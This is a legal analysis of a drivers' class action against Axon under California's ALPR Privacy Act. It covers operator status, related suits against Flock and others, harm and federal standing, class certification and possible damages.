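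The act's structure helps Axon more. The public comment rule applies to "a public agency that operates or intends to operate an ALPR system", according to FindLaw, and under the next subsection, data hosting does not count as sharing. Together, these provisions suggest that the legislature expected some police departments to operate systems while other organizations stored the data. The removal of "stores or maintains" from the bill's definition of an operator supports this reading and is probably Axon's best argument against liability for hosting alone.

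Axon could add that the drivers' theory would cover too many companies. Its standard contract, the *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (July 2026), allows it to send customers' data to subcontractors for storage. If storing plate data made a company an operator, each of those subcontractors would need its own policy. The drivers can avoid this result by relying on the combination of things Axon does, since a company that only rents out server space does not also read plates, check hotlists or give officers a search page.

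A police department's own policy could also support Axon if it identified the department as the operator and named one of its commanders as custodian, though that would not rule out a second operator. The state prison agency's policy supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the agency describes itself as an end-user of a system it subscribes to, which implies that someone else, perhaps the vendor, operates it.

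### What Axon's contracts add

The contracts favor Axon on ownership. Under the July 2026 agreement, customers keep all rights in their content and are "solely responsible for uploading, sharing, managing and deleting" it. Customers take title to the cameras when Axon hands them to the shipper. They must also get any permits needed to put up an Outpost. Axon is further removed from the Lightpost hardware because Ubicquia provides the warranty and a third party installs it.

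California cities have signed similar terms. Santa Ana's contract uses Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement for Agency* (2022), in which a clause headed "Agency Owns Agency Content" stays in force after the contract ends. Those terms date from March 2022, when Axon sold plate readers for patrol cars but did not yet sell roadside ones.

Under the act, responsibility depends on who operates the system, not who owns the data. The July 2026 agreement gives the police the contents of the database and leaves Axon with all rights in its software and services. San Rafael's *Five Year Agreement with Axon Enterprise Inc* (2024) has the same division in its price list for other products, with 70 body cameras listed as hardware and separate charges for software, including storage in Axon Evidence. A city with such a contract owns its cameras but needs a subscription to use Axon's cloud.

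The July 2026 agreement defines Axon's cloud services as "provided and operated by Axon" and includes storage, processing, analytics and data retention among them. Since the act defines an ALPR system as a database, the drivers could present this wording as Axon's admission that it operates an ALPR system. Axon could reply that it used "operated" in the ordinary sense of keeping a website running, without a California statute in mind.

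The phrase is also recent. An undated earlier version of the agreement, Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement*, calls the cloud services "Axon's web services". It says the customer "controls and owns" all rights in its content, whereas the 2026 version drops the word "controls". The earlier version covers the Lightpost, so it probably dates from 2025 or later. Most of the class period since 2023 therefore came before the wording that helps the drivers most. The difference might not matter much to a judge, because the servers did the same job under either definition.

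Other terms divide control between Axon and its customers. Under the July 2026 agreement, customers choose how long to keep their content, from 30 days to 99 years. That clause covers cloud content in general, and Axon may have separate settings for plate reads. Axon can also suspend a customer whose use breaks the law. The drivers could argue that this power makes Axon partly responsible for the system, although many cloud providers reserve the same right without controlling their customers' operations.

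The agreement makes customers responsible for using the services lawfully and for getting any consents they need. This may help Axon in a dispute with a police department over who should pay. But it would not excuse Axon from a duty the act places on it directly, because drivers never signed the agreement and a company cannot contract out of a statute that protects other people.

### Could Axon be an end-user instead?

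If Axon is not an operator, the drivers could still argue that it is an end-user, which must also publish a policy. Axon says its staff access agency data only to handle support requests. That is still access, but a judge might hesitate to treat a technician fixing a fault as an end-user.

The Fusus terms go further and, in both versions of the agreement, let Axon "collect, use, transfer, disclose and otherwise process" customers' content for several purposes, including monitoring how customers use Fusus and "undertaking data analytics". The Outpost sends its plate reads to Fusus. The clause gives the drivers a reason to ask for evidence of whether Axon has analyzed plate reads for its own purposes, but it does not prove that Axon has done so.

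Axon also has a program that uses customers' content to develop its products. In the Kentucky testimony, Axon calls the program "fully optional" and says an agency "may join". But under the July 2026 agreement, Axon enrolls customers in the basic version by default, and they have to email the company to leave. An agency can refuse under either description, but the two give different impressions of how many agencies take part. Axon must remove identifying information and bar its staff from viewing the original content, except as needed for deletion.

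According to the testimony, the program does not use full plate reads, which is consistent with the half-plate in the sample entry from Axon's document on reading errors. So the program may involve pieces of plate images without any record that Axon could use to follow a car. It is uncertain whether taking those pieces from the database counts as "using" the system, and doing so would be a weak basis for a case about tracking millions of drivers.

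Search logs may be a better basis for holding Axon responsible. Axon's contracts generally call it a "processor", which handles personal data on a customer's instructions. But for usage data, which includes query logs, the July 2026 agreement makes Axon an "independent Data Controller", which decides for itself why and how to use the data. Axon may use this data to develop and improve its products, to the extent privacy law allows. A log of plate searches would normally contain plate numbers. However, "processor" and "controller" are terms from European-style privacy law, and the California act uses neither, so these labels do not determine whether Axon is responsible under it.

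Axon may also fall under an exclusion that applies to end-users but not to operators. The definition of end-user excludes anyone, except a police agency, who may receive motor vehicle records under a federal driver privacy law. That law allows disclosure to private companies that carry out a government agency's functions on its behalf, which is close to how Axon describes its role. If the exclusion covers Axon, the drivers will have to prove that it is an operator.

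### The litigation against Flock

Drivers are already making similar arguments against Flock in *In re Flock Group Inc. Automated License Plate Reader Litigation*, No. 3:26-cv-02375, before Judge Vince Chhabria in the Northern District of California. One of the suits, filed by Gibbs Mura, moved to federal court in March 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Privacy claims target nationwide access to California surveillance network* (2026). A judge later combined it with two others.

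On June 25, Chhabria chose lawyers from Bursor & Fisher and Edelson, rather than Gibbs Mura, as interim lead counsel for the combined case. Their record in plate reader litigation gave them an advantage, according to Daily Journal's *Judge picks Bursor, Edelson to lead Flock privacy litigation* (2026). Bursor & Fisher (2026) describe the central claim as the sharing of millions of drivers' information with federal and out-of-state police without a compliant privacy policy.

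Gibbs Mura's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in April before the cases were joined, gives the fullest account of the drivers' theory. It includes a claim under the ALPR Privacy Act and four others, including negligence and invasion of privacy. The lead lawyers may have changed the claims since then.

According to the complaint, Flock "owns and operates" its camera network, oversees the data warehouse and controls the software. Flock keeps ownership of its cameras and explains on its website why customers can't buy them, so the drivers do not have to rely on hosting alone.

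The complaint gives figures for outside access to three cities' data:

- **San Francisco:** agencies outside California searched the police department's database more than 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025.
- **Los Altos:** agencies from 48 other states searched the city's database more than a million times in 2024 and 2025.
- **El Cajon:** the city's network shares data with more than 300 out-of-state agencies.

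These are allegations, though the lawyers cite a newspaper investigation for San Francisco, a local group's analysis for Los Altos and the police department's own Flock page for El Cajon. Flock offers a nationwide search, and one such search probably counts once in every database it reaches, so most of the officers behind the 1.6 million searches may have had no particular interest in San Francisco. The search counts are better evidence of how many outsiders could search the data than of how many Californians they investigated.

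Two other incidents, if they happened as alleged, make it hard for Flock to say that its customers made all the decisions about sharing. According to the complaint, the Mountain View Police Department (MVPD) found that federal agencies had accessed its cameras' data through a nationwide search tool that was "enabled without MVPD's permission or knowledge". In Los Altos, at least one federal agency allegedly searched the database even after the police had set it to block federal and out-of-state access.

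According to the complaint, the act bars both California police and Flock from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. But the act's section on sharing limits only public agencies, which weakens the sharing claim. The drivers also claim that Flock violated an operator's duties on security and authorized use. That claim may be stronger, but they must show that Flock is an operator.

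The plaintiffs say that Flock blames its customers for any violations. They cite a Politico interview in which Flock's chief executive reportedly said that its product "allows communities to put safeguards into the product". Flock may defend itself differently in court.

Flock Safety's *California SB34*, a guide for private organizations, also treats customers as operators, discussing the operator's duties for those that "operate these systems". But Flock has its own California policy. The two are easiest to reconcile if a vendor and its customer can both be operators, although Flock may have published the policy only as a precaution.

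Coverage of the case up to early December mentions no ruling on a motion to dismiss. Richards (2026) reported on December 3 in *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* that another proposed class action accuses Flock of letting federal and out-of-state police search its California data.

### The suits against Motorola and Motive

Motorola and its subsidiary Vigilant face similar claims. Bilyk (2026) reported in *Motorola targeted with class action over license plate reader cameras* that drivers accuse Motorola of sharing plate data with federal immigration agents. Drivers in *Rojas v. Motorola Solutions* say the company shared their data without notice or consent, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Motorola Solutions License Plate Readers Violate California Privacy*.

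Gibbs Mura filed its amended complaint against Motorola and Vigilant on July 16. The complaint alleges that they knowingly enabled unlawful sharing, had an inadequate privacy policy and profited from drivers' data. The firm describes Vigilant VehicleManager as a centralized database that stores plate reads and makes them available to police customers. If that is right, Vigilant, like Axon, runs the software that police search, but it may pool data in a way that Axon says it does not. These accounts do not report a ruling on whether Motorola or Vigilant is an operator.

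A suit in California federal court accuses Motive Technologies, which sells fleet management software, of secretly running a plate surveillance network through its AI software, according to Law360's *Tech Co.'s 'Mass Surveillance' Tracks U.S. Drivers, Suit Says*. If Motive collected plates without its customers knowing, it could not easily argue that they operated the system. Axon has a stronger case for placing responsibility on its customers because they buy plate readers on purpose. The Law360 summary does not mention a ruling.

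### How Axon compares

Axon does much of what Flock does, including making cameras and running the database that police search. It also makes a similar argument about its customers' control. Some cities dropped Flock and bought Axon cameras, which 404 Media calls "equivalent systems".

Axon's case differs from Flock's mainly in camera ownership and data sharing. Axon sells its cameras to the police, while Flock keeps ownership of its cameras. Axon says it has no national pool of plate data and that agencies share only if they choose to. The drivers suing Flock can point to millions of outside searches, whereas the early reports on the Axon suit mention none.

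The evidence for Axon's sharing rules is mostly its own testimony from September 2026, which is written in the present tense, so the rules may have been different in 2023. The testimony also shows that Axon can retrieve plate data if it has to. Axon sends subpoenas and warrants on to the agency, but it says it must obey a valid court order addressed to Axon itself and would warn the agency first where the law allows. It would not need this procedure if it could not retrieve the data.

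These differences would help Axon more against a claim of illegal sharing than against a claim about a missing policy, since an operator needs a policy even if it shares nothing.

Chhabria may be the first to decide how the act applies to a company that runs plate readers for police. The ruling would not bind the judge in Axon's case, but it would come from the same federal district. If Chhabria finds that Flock is an operator because it owns the cameras, Axon can point out that it sells its cameras. If he finds that Flock is an operator because it runs the database, Axon will have much more trouble arguing that the same rule should not apply to Fusus.

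## Does a missing privacy policy harm a driver?

If Axon is an operator and has no policy, it has broken the ALPR Privacy Act, but the drivers must also show that the violation harmed them. California Civil Code section 1798.90.54 gives the right to sue to "an individual who has been harmed by a violation", and only against someone who "knowingly caused the harm". Two California appeals courts published decisions in 2026 on what counts as harm, and lawyers disagree about how far they conflict. The drivers also chose federal court, which has its own test of injury, so they could meet the state test and still lose their case on the federal one.

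### What counts as harm under the act

Section 1798.90.54 gives three examples of how a person can be harmed: unauthorized access to plate data, unauthorized use of it, and a breach of the system's security. In each, someone gets or uses data without authorization. A driver who complains only that a company failed to publish a privacy policy can't point to anyone who did so. But the section introduces the examples with "including, but not limited to", so they don't rule out harm from a missing policy.

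The remedies give the drivers some support. A court may award actual damages of at least $2,500, which suggests that the legislature expected some real harms to be hard to value in money. Axon can answer that the minimum applies only after a driver has shown some harm.

### The parking garage case

Brendan Bartholomew parked several times in 2022 and 2023 at a medical center garage on Divisadero Street in San Francisco. The garage's system printed his plate number on the ticket when he drove in, and a kiosk showed it when he left, according to 860 AM The Answer's *License plate scans could rev up class actions vs CA parking garages*. In February 2024 he sued the garage's owner, Parking Concepts, for collecting his plate number and adding it to a database without the public privacy policy the act requires.

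Parking Concepts replied that it kept no searchable database and so had no ALPR system. It also said that it had not mishandled Bartholomew's plate number or shared it with anyone, so he had suffered no harm. Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed that he had not been harmed and dismissed the case.

On February 5, 2026, three justices of California's First District Court of Appeal revived the lawsuit. They concluded that the garage's cameras and software did count as an ALPR system, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

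The justices agreed with the garage that a scan alone does not entitle a driver to sue. They required "harm beyond a mere statutory violation", as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *No Policy, No Problem?* quotes the opinion, but thought a missing policy met that requirement. Justice Mark Simons reasoned that the act places no specific restrictions on how an operator uses plate data. Its main protection is the public policy, which tells people who is collecting their data and what happens to it. A company that collects plates without a policy therefore "harms these individuals by violating this right to know", in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Technology* (2026).

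Simons added that operators' policies list the authorized uses of their data, and that without such a list it is "much more difficult to hold them accountable for unauthorized uses". The act itself gives unauthorized use as an example of harm.

The court did not require a loss of money or any misuse of the data. It also refused to make exceptions for small systems or for customers who could have avoided the cameras by parking elsewhere. The justices accepted that the legislature had large-scale surveillance in mind, not garages with one or two cameras. Axon's network is much closer to large-scale surveillance.

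A critic could call the reasoning circular because it treats the missing policy as both the violation and the harm. The court avoids that problem only if the policy is more central to the act than the other requirements are. The act's text partly supports this, since most of the limits on an operator come from the policy.

The facts of the Axon case are better for drivers in one way and worse in another. Bartholomew's ticket told him that a machine had read his plate, whereas a driver who passes an Outpost or a patrol car usually gets no notice. But a garage customer who dislikes a policy can park somewhere else, while a driver who read Axon's policy would still have to use the same roads and pass the same cameras. Axon could argue that publishing a policy would therefore have changed nothing for the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs would have to rely on the court's point about accountability: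 a driver who knew the rules could complain to the city council or notice when someone broke them.

The *Bartholomew* ruling covered only the complaint, so Bartholomew still has to prove his allegations in San Francisco. The court expressly left open whether an incomplete policy causes the same harm, and whether a driver can sue over a policy that a company published but did not carry out.

On May 13, the California Supreme Court declined to review *Bartholomew*, so the decision remains a precedent that California trial courts must normally follow. Declining review does not mean the court endorsed the decision.

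### The second appeals court

On July 20, the Fourth District Court of Appeal ruled against a driver in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*. Guillermo Mata had sued DRN, the repossession data company, in 2021. He called DRN's policy lip service and argued that the company had not posted it conspicuously, according to Katten's *ALPR Update*. He did not claim that anyone had stolen, leaked or misused his data, the trade publication CURepossession reported in *California Appeals Court Hands Major Victory to DRN in Landmark LPR Case* (2026).

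A San Diego judge granted DRN summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. The appeals court unanimously agreed, holding that a driver cannot sue on a "subjective belief" that a company invaded his privacy, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026).

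The court relied on the act's words "harmed by a violation". If a violation were itself a harm, the legislature would not have needed the word "harmed". Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *From "Right to Know" To "Show Me The Harm"* explains that a plaintiff must therefore prove both a violation and a harm that it caused. Mata could not establish any of the three harms the act lists as examples, according to McGuireWoods' *California Court Rules Automated License Plate Recognition Law Requires Actual Harm* (2026). The court did not decide whether DRN had violated the act.

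### Do the two decisions agree?

Both courts require harm beyond the violation itself, and neither treats a scan alone as harmful. They differ over whether a driver's lack of information counts as harm. The *Mata* court doubted *Bartholomew*'s "right to know" theory but did not rule on it, because nobody disputed that DRN had published a policy with the required contents.

Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print* calls this an appellate split, while Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass says the decisions are in tension. "Tension" seems more accurate, because one court ruled on a company with no policy and the other on a company with a full one, so a trial judge could follow both. The *Mata* court's doubts still give Axon a reasoned argument that *Bartholomew* was wrong.

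Whether the drivers can show harm therefore depends heavily on what Axon has published. If it has no policy at all, *Bartholomew* favors the drivers and *Mata* does not directly contradict it. If it has a complete policy, the drivers are in Mata's position and need evidence of some other harm. If Axon's general privacy policy for its cloud services omits some of the required items, the case could fall between the two, and neither court has said whether an incomplete policy is enough to harm anyone.

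The drivers could also argue that a missing policy fits one of the act's own examples, "unauthorized use". Their argument would be that if Axon has no policy, it has authorized no purposes, so every search of their plates is unauthorized. This would satisfy even the *Mata* court's approach. But it would also make every missing policy count automatically as a misuse of data, and a judge who gives the word "harmed" a separate meaning may not accept that.

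The California Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. In September, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked it to review *Mata*. They had already backed Mata in the appeals court, in the ACLU of Northern California's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). According to King, they argue that the act and the state constitution's right to privacy exist to protect people from mass collection of personal information, so the collection is the harm. That goes further than *Bartholomew*, where the justices said a scan alone was not enough. The Supreme Court normally has at most 90 days to act on a request for review. That period would have ended around the end of November, but coverage up to early December does not report the court's answer.

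### What Axon would have to know

The drivers must also show that Axon "knowingly" caused the harm. This could mean that Axon knew the relevant facts, or that it knew it was breaking the law.

The first meaning would be easy to prove, because Axon knows that its software stores plate reads and knows what is on its own website. The second would give Axon a better defense, since it could say it honestly believed that the police were the operators and had to publish the policies.

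The text favors the first meaning. Section 1798.90.54 allows punitive damages only for "willful or reckless disregard of the law", but the part about who can be sued refers to "the harm". The legislature therefore seems to have distinguished knowing about the harm from knowing about the law. California's Penal Code also defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts, not of their illegality, though that definition is for criminal cases.

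Some precedent favors Axon. In *Navarro v. Data* (2022), a federal trial court in California described the section as requiring "actual harm and a knowing violation", according to Katten. A "knowing violation" could mean that the company must have known it was violating something. The ruling does not bind the judge in Axon's case.

If knowledge of the law does matter, the answer may depend on the year. McGuireWoods writes that *Bartholomew* set off a wave of class actions and of investigations into plate reader operators and vendors. After February 2026, Axon could hardly claim that it had never considered whether the act applied to it. That claim would be more believable for 2023, when the class period begins and few people were suing under the act.

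### Why federal court adds a hurdle

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, so a person who sues in one must have standing. This means the person has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Congress or a state legislature can let people sue over violations of a statute, but a violation is not automatically a concrete injury.

The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches. During the period at issue, it sent reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 class members to other businesses. The US Supreme Court held that those people had standing because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had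 not sent those files to anyone, so the Court held that they had no standing to seek damages over the alerts. It compared the alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer.

The Court looked for a close relationship between the plaintiff's injury and a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. The harm need not be physical or financial. Disclosing private information or intruding on someone's private affairs can qualify.

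*TransUnion* is a serious problem for a claim about a missing policy. The plaintiffs in that case also complained about how TransUnion sent them information they were legally entitled to. The Court said that a failure to provide information is not a concrete injury if it has no adverse effects. Axon can argue that this is exactly the drivers' situation, because they did not get a document and nothing happened to them as a result. *Bartholomew* does not resolve that objection, because a California court's reading of "harmed" in a California statute does not determine what the US Constitution requires.

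Before *TransUnion*, plaintiffs in data breach class actions argued that everyone in the stolen files had suffered the same loss of privacy or faced the same future risk. The decision seemed to limit both arguments greatly, according to JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's law and technology journal.

### How the Ninth Circuit treats privacy claims

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, has decided privacy cases both ways.

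Two of its older decisions help the drivers. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), Illinois users sued Facebook, alleging that it had made digital templates of their faces without consent or the public retention policy that state law required. The court found standing because the templates could identify people in other photos. In a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of logged-out users, the court found standing because the company had allegedly compiled their visits to other websites into detailed profiles. The drivers can compare those profiles to a searchable history of where a car has been.

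*Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) helps Axon. Ashley Popa browsed a pet supply store's website that used a Microsoft program to record visitors' clicks and mouse movements. The court compared this to a store clerk watching shoppers and found that the program had collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private about her. The court relied largely on *TransUnion* and held that her injury was not "remotely similar" to one courts have traditionally recognized, according to Law360's *Mealey's Data Privacy* (2025).

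Axon could also cite *Bryant v. Compass Group*, a 2020 decision from the federal appeals court in Chicago. It involved a vending machine that took fingerprints and the same Illinois law as *Patel*. The court held that the plaintiff had standing to sue over the lack of consent but not over the lack of a public policy, because publishing a policy was a duty to the public in general. That reasoning is close to Axon's best argument. However, the decision does not bind California judges, and the Ninth Circuit did not separate the two duties in *Patel*.

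### A visible plate and a stored history

Axon's most intuitive argument is that a license plate is not private. The state requires drivers to display it, and anyone on the sidewalk may write it down or photograph it. The law traditionally does not treat watching someone on a public street as an intrusion. On this view, an Axon camera resembles the store clerk in *Popa*.

The drivers can answer that a clerk does not remember every shopper, and nobody on the sidewalk records every plate for a month and then combines the list with those from 50 other corners. Repeated reads of one plate may show which clinic, church or union office the driver visits, and how often. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has made a similar argument against San Jose's plate readers, comparing their data to phone location records that can reveal "intimate details about a person's life", as quoted in KTVU's *Judge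 issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*.

The drivers seem to have the stronger argument in principle, since a collection of facts can reveal what none of them does alone. But they have to show that this is true of their own data. A plaintiff whose car passed two Axon cameras last year has no revealing history in the database, while one who commutes past eight of them every day probably does. A department that deletes reads after 30 days also never holds more than a month of anyone's travel. If Axon keeps each agency's data separate, as it says, a driver's reads in two cities might not form one history unless the agencies share them.

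Even if the reads form a detailed history, Axon can argue under *TransUnion* that a read no officer ever looked up has injured nobody, like a defamatory letter left in a drawer. The drivers can reply that *TransUnion* concerned harm to reputation, which requires that someone else see the information, whereas an intrusion can be complete when someone gathers it. In the Facebook tracking case, gathering the information was enough. Axon's logs may still matter because they should show whether anyone searched for the plaintiffs' plates. The drivers suing Flock have an easier task because they allege that outside agencies searched the data on a large scale.

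The drivers also have to keep their state and federal arguments consistent. They need to stress the missing policy under *Bartholomew*, because the court said that a scan alone was not enough, but they also need to stress the tracking under *TransUnion*, since a missing document may not count as an injury. Their best course is probably to combine the two arguments and say that Axon secretly built up a record of their movements. This is consistent with *Bartholomew*, where the court found the harm in "collecting and maintaining" plate data without a policy. A complaint mostly about the missing policy would be at greater risk under *TransUnion*.

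### Federal rulings in 2026

Coverage up to early December reports no federal ruling on whether a driver has standing to sue a company like Axon under the ALPR Privacy Act. The combined case against Flock may produce the first. Until then, the closest guides are rulings about other kinds of data.

In May, a federal judge in San Francisco let most of the privacy claims in a suit over smart TVs proceed. The judge found that collecting and selling identifiable viewing histories was a sufficient injury, according to Law360's *Smart TV Viewer Data Class Action Narrowed, But Privacy Claims Proceed* (2026). A history of trips seems at least as personal as a viewing history. However, the TV case also involved the sale of data, and Axon says it does not use plate data for marketing.

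By contrast, a federal judge in October dismissed a suit by California drivers who accused Meta of unlawfully collecting information from the website of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The drivers had argued that the collection was invasive enough for standing even if the information was not sensitive, according to Law360's *Meta's Data Collection From DMV Is Invasive, Calif. Drivers Say*. The judge ruled that they had not shown that Meta obtained anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*. If the judge in Axon's case asks the same question, the drivers will need to describe what the reads revealed about them, not just how many there were.

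In May, a federal judge in Florida found that a driver had no standing to sue a parking company over its use of his personal information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Parking Management Firm Sheds Vehicle Data Collection Suit* (2026). The company had used the information to mail him a bill for parking without paying, and the judge saw no injury in getting a bill he owed. The ruling is less relevant to plate readers than it looks, because the Axon plaintiffs are not complaining about a bill.

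Judges have also disagreed about plate readers in cases against the police. One federal court treated them as mass surveillance, according to *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026). Another held that using Flock cameras is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, according to *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (Reason, 2026). *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that a state judge in San Jose dismissed a challenge to the city's network of more than 500 readers, following an earlier ruling that drivers on public streets have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Those cases apply different legal tests, but each side can use their reasoning about whether a record of public travel is private.

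### What happens if the drivers lack standing

A federal judge who finds no standing must dismiss the case without deciding whether Axon broke the law. The drivers could then file the same claim in a California trial court, which does not have to follow the federal standing rule. They would still have to show harm under the act, but *Bartholomew* would carry much more weight there. The delay might make them miss the three-year filing deadline, although California courts can pause a deadline while a plaintiff pursues the same claim elsewhere.

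If the plaintiffs lack standing in a case that a company moved from state court to federal court, the judge sends it back instead of dismissing it. Companies often make that move in large class actions. Home Depot, for example, moved a suit over Flock cameras in its parking lots from a county court to federal court, according to Daily Journal's *Home Depot sued over license plate reader use in parking lots*. The two sides can then swap their usual positions on standing. In an Oregon class action against the convenience store chain Plaid Pantry, the plaintiffs tried to return to state court by arguing that their complaint did not establish standing, according to Simon, the federal judge in the case.

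Axon therefore has reason to be careful with this defense. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in his dissent in *TransUnion* that companies might regret the ruling, because it could leave state courts as the only place to hear such claims. If Axon persuades the judge that the drivers have no standing, they can refile in state court in San Francisco, where the local appeals court decided *Bartholomew*. Axon could not easily move the case back to federal court, because it would have to prove the standing it had just denied. It might prefer to argue first that it is not an operator, which would defeat the claim in either court. But a federal judge has to be satisfied that the drivers have standing before ruling on that argument, even if neither side raises the issue.

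## Can millions of drivers sue together, and what could Axon owe?

Even if the drivers who sued can show that Axon harmed them, they can win money for other drivers only after a court certifies a class, which lets the suit proceed for the whole group. At the statutory minimum of $2,500 each, Axon would owe four plaintiffs $10,000 and could in theory owe a class of a million drivers $2.5 billion.

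### The tests for a class

Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the class must be too large for everyone to join the suit separately, and its members must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent everyone fairly. If the class wants damages, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives.

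The number of drivers will not be an obstacle to a class action. They can also argue that a class action is the only practical way to bring these claims, because few people would sue a large company alone over $2,500. Many companies defend against class actions with contracts that send customers to private arbitration, but Axon lacks that defense because most drivers have never signed anything with it.

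The harder test is whether the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a question counts as shared only if one answer resolves it for everyone. Several questions in the Axon case seem to pass, such as whether Axon had a policy on its website and what it knew about that website, because the answers are the same for every driver.

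Whether Axon is an operator is probably a shared question too, since Fusus and Axon Evidence do much the same job for every police department. Axon could argue that the answer varies between departments, because its contracts differ and have changed since 2023, and because some cities use patrol car cameras while others use Outposts. These differences would matter more if the judge thought the answer depended on who controls the cameras rather than who runs the database.

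### Questions that differ from driver to driver

Harm is the issue most likely to need a separate answer for each driver. If a missing policy is enough to harm a driver, as the appeals court held in *Bartholomew*, the harm is the same for the whole class. If the harm is tracking, it varies with how often Axon's cameras read each driver's plate, where the cameras were and how long the police kept the reads.

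Stressing the tracking would help the drivers show a concrete injury in federal court, but it would also make their claims less alike.

The Supreme Court added to the problem in *TransUnion* by saying that no class member can recover damages without standing. It did not say whether a judge must remove uninjured people before certifying a class. The Ninth Circuit held in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022) that a class may include more than a few uninjured people if the shared questions still outweigh the individual ones. The Supreme Court took up the issue in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in 2025 without deciding it.

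Another problem is that a plate identifies a car, not a driver. A couple may share one car, and a plumber may drive a van that belongs to an employer. The act lets "an individual" sue, so a company with a fleet of vans presumably can't claim for them, but the plumber might be able to. Limiting the class to registered owners would make its members easier to find through motor vehicle records. But it would include parents whose children do all the driving and leave out people who drive someone else's car every day.

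The police may also have deleted most of the evidence. With a 30-day retention period, a read from 2023 would have been deleted long before the suit, unless it belonged to an open case. Axon might then be unable to say whose plates its cameras had read, let alone how often. The Ninth Circuit held in *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017) that plaintiffs do not have to show in advance an easy way to identify every class member. But the drivers would still need some way to decide who gets paid, such as sworn statements about regular routes past known cameras.

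Because of the suit, Axon must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence in its control. The drivers could ask it to stop automatically deleting plate reads, but their privacy suit would then cause Axon to keep more data on everyone. Keeping only a list of plates and read counts, without times or places, might be a workable compromise.

### Mata v. Digital Recognition Network

A California judge has already certified a very large class under the ALPR Privacy Act. The defendant was DRN, which sells location data from its camera cars to marketers, repossession companies and insurers, according to SFGATE (2024).

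Guillermo Mata said DRN had photographed his plate more than 70 times and used the images to build a timeline of his movements, according to Trellis' *California Class Action Alert*. The ACLU of Northern California reported more than 50 scans of his two vehicles. It said in its brief that the scans revealed his home address, where and when he worked, and the pattern of his wife's medical treatment.

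In September 2023, the San Diego court certified a class of California residents whose California plates DRN or an affiliate had recorded in the state at least 15 times since June 2017. Mata's lawyers estimated that the class had 23 million members. Members were included automatically unless they opted out, and Styf (2024) reported that the deadline was March 7, 2024.

Neither Trellis nor SFGATE gives the court's reasons for certifying the class, but the 15-read minimum suggests how the plaintiffs dealt with differences between drivers. A driver whose plate DRN had recorded only once could hardly complain of a travel history, but every class member had at least 15 reads. The court could also easily check who met the minimum using DRN's own records. A website let Californians check whether DRN had scanned their plates, so the lawyers did not have to find every member themselves.

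The drivers suing Axon could propose a similar minimum, but it would be harder to apply. DRN kept its reads for years in its own single database, whereas Axon says it stores each police department's data separately, and many of the reads may be gone. The San Diego ruling also would not bind the judge in Axon's case, because it came from a state court under California's class action rules, which are similar but not identical to Rule 23.

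DRN's main defense was that nobody in the class had suffered any harm. It also argued that the act does not prohibit collecting or storing plate data.

Accounts of *Mata* mention no free speech defense, although DRN had made that argument when it sued Arkansas officials over a state law restricting private plate readers, claiming a First Amendment right to photograph plates and share the images. A federal appeals court dismissed that case in 2015 without reaching the free speech question, because the officials did not enforce the law. The argument would probably be weaker for Axon because California lets companies collect plate data and requires them to publicly disclose what they do with it, and courts usually accept disclosure rules more readily than bans on speech.

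On May 3, 2024, two weeks before the case against DRN was scheduled for trial, the judge tentatively ruled that Mata could not sue because he had "not sustained any physical, mental, or monetary injury" from improper access or use. The judge made that ruling final in July 2024. According to Manatt, only Mata's own lawyers had looked up his data, with his permission, and he had never visited DRN's website to read its policy before suing.

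The appeals court upheld the ruling in July 2026, relying partly on the act's legislative history. According to Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass, one report on the bill described lawsuits by people harmed by improper use of plate data, and another described suits by people whose information had been unlawfully disclosed. Neither example involved only a failure to follow the act.

The class in *Mata* got none of the $57.5 billion it sought, even though it had been certified, because its lead plaintiff could not prove harm. The appeals court ruled on that ground and did not reject large classes under the act. Axon will probably question the plaintiffs in its case closely about whether they ever looked for a policy and what they would have done if they had found one.

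An earlier class action over plate readers at California shopping malls also ended in summary judgment. The plaintiffs had sought more than $1 billion, according to *Class Action Win One of Top Verdicts 2022* (2023) by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that represented one of the defendants.

### How the damages add up

The act allows "actual damages, but not less than liquidated damages" of $2,500. Liquidated damages are a sum fixed by statute that a court may award without proof of the exact loss. Under *Mata*, a plaintiff must still prove some harm to receive this minimum.

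The totals below illustrate how the minimum adds up. They are not estimates of how many drivers are in the class or how often Axon's cameras read their plates.

| Drivers who recover | $2,500 per driver | $2,500 per read, at 10 reads per driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 100,000 | $250 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1 million | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

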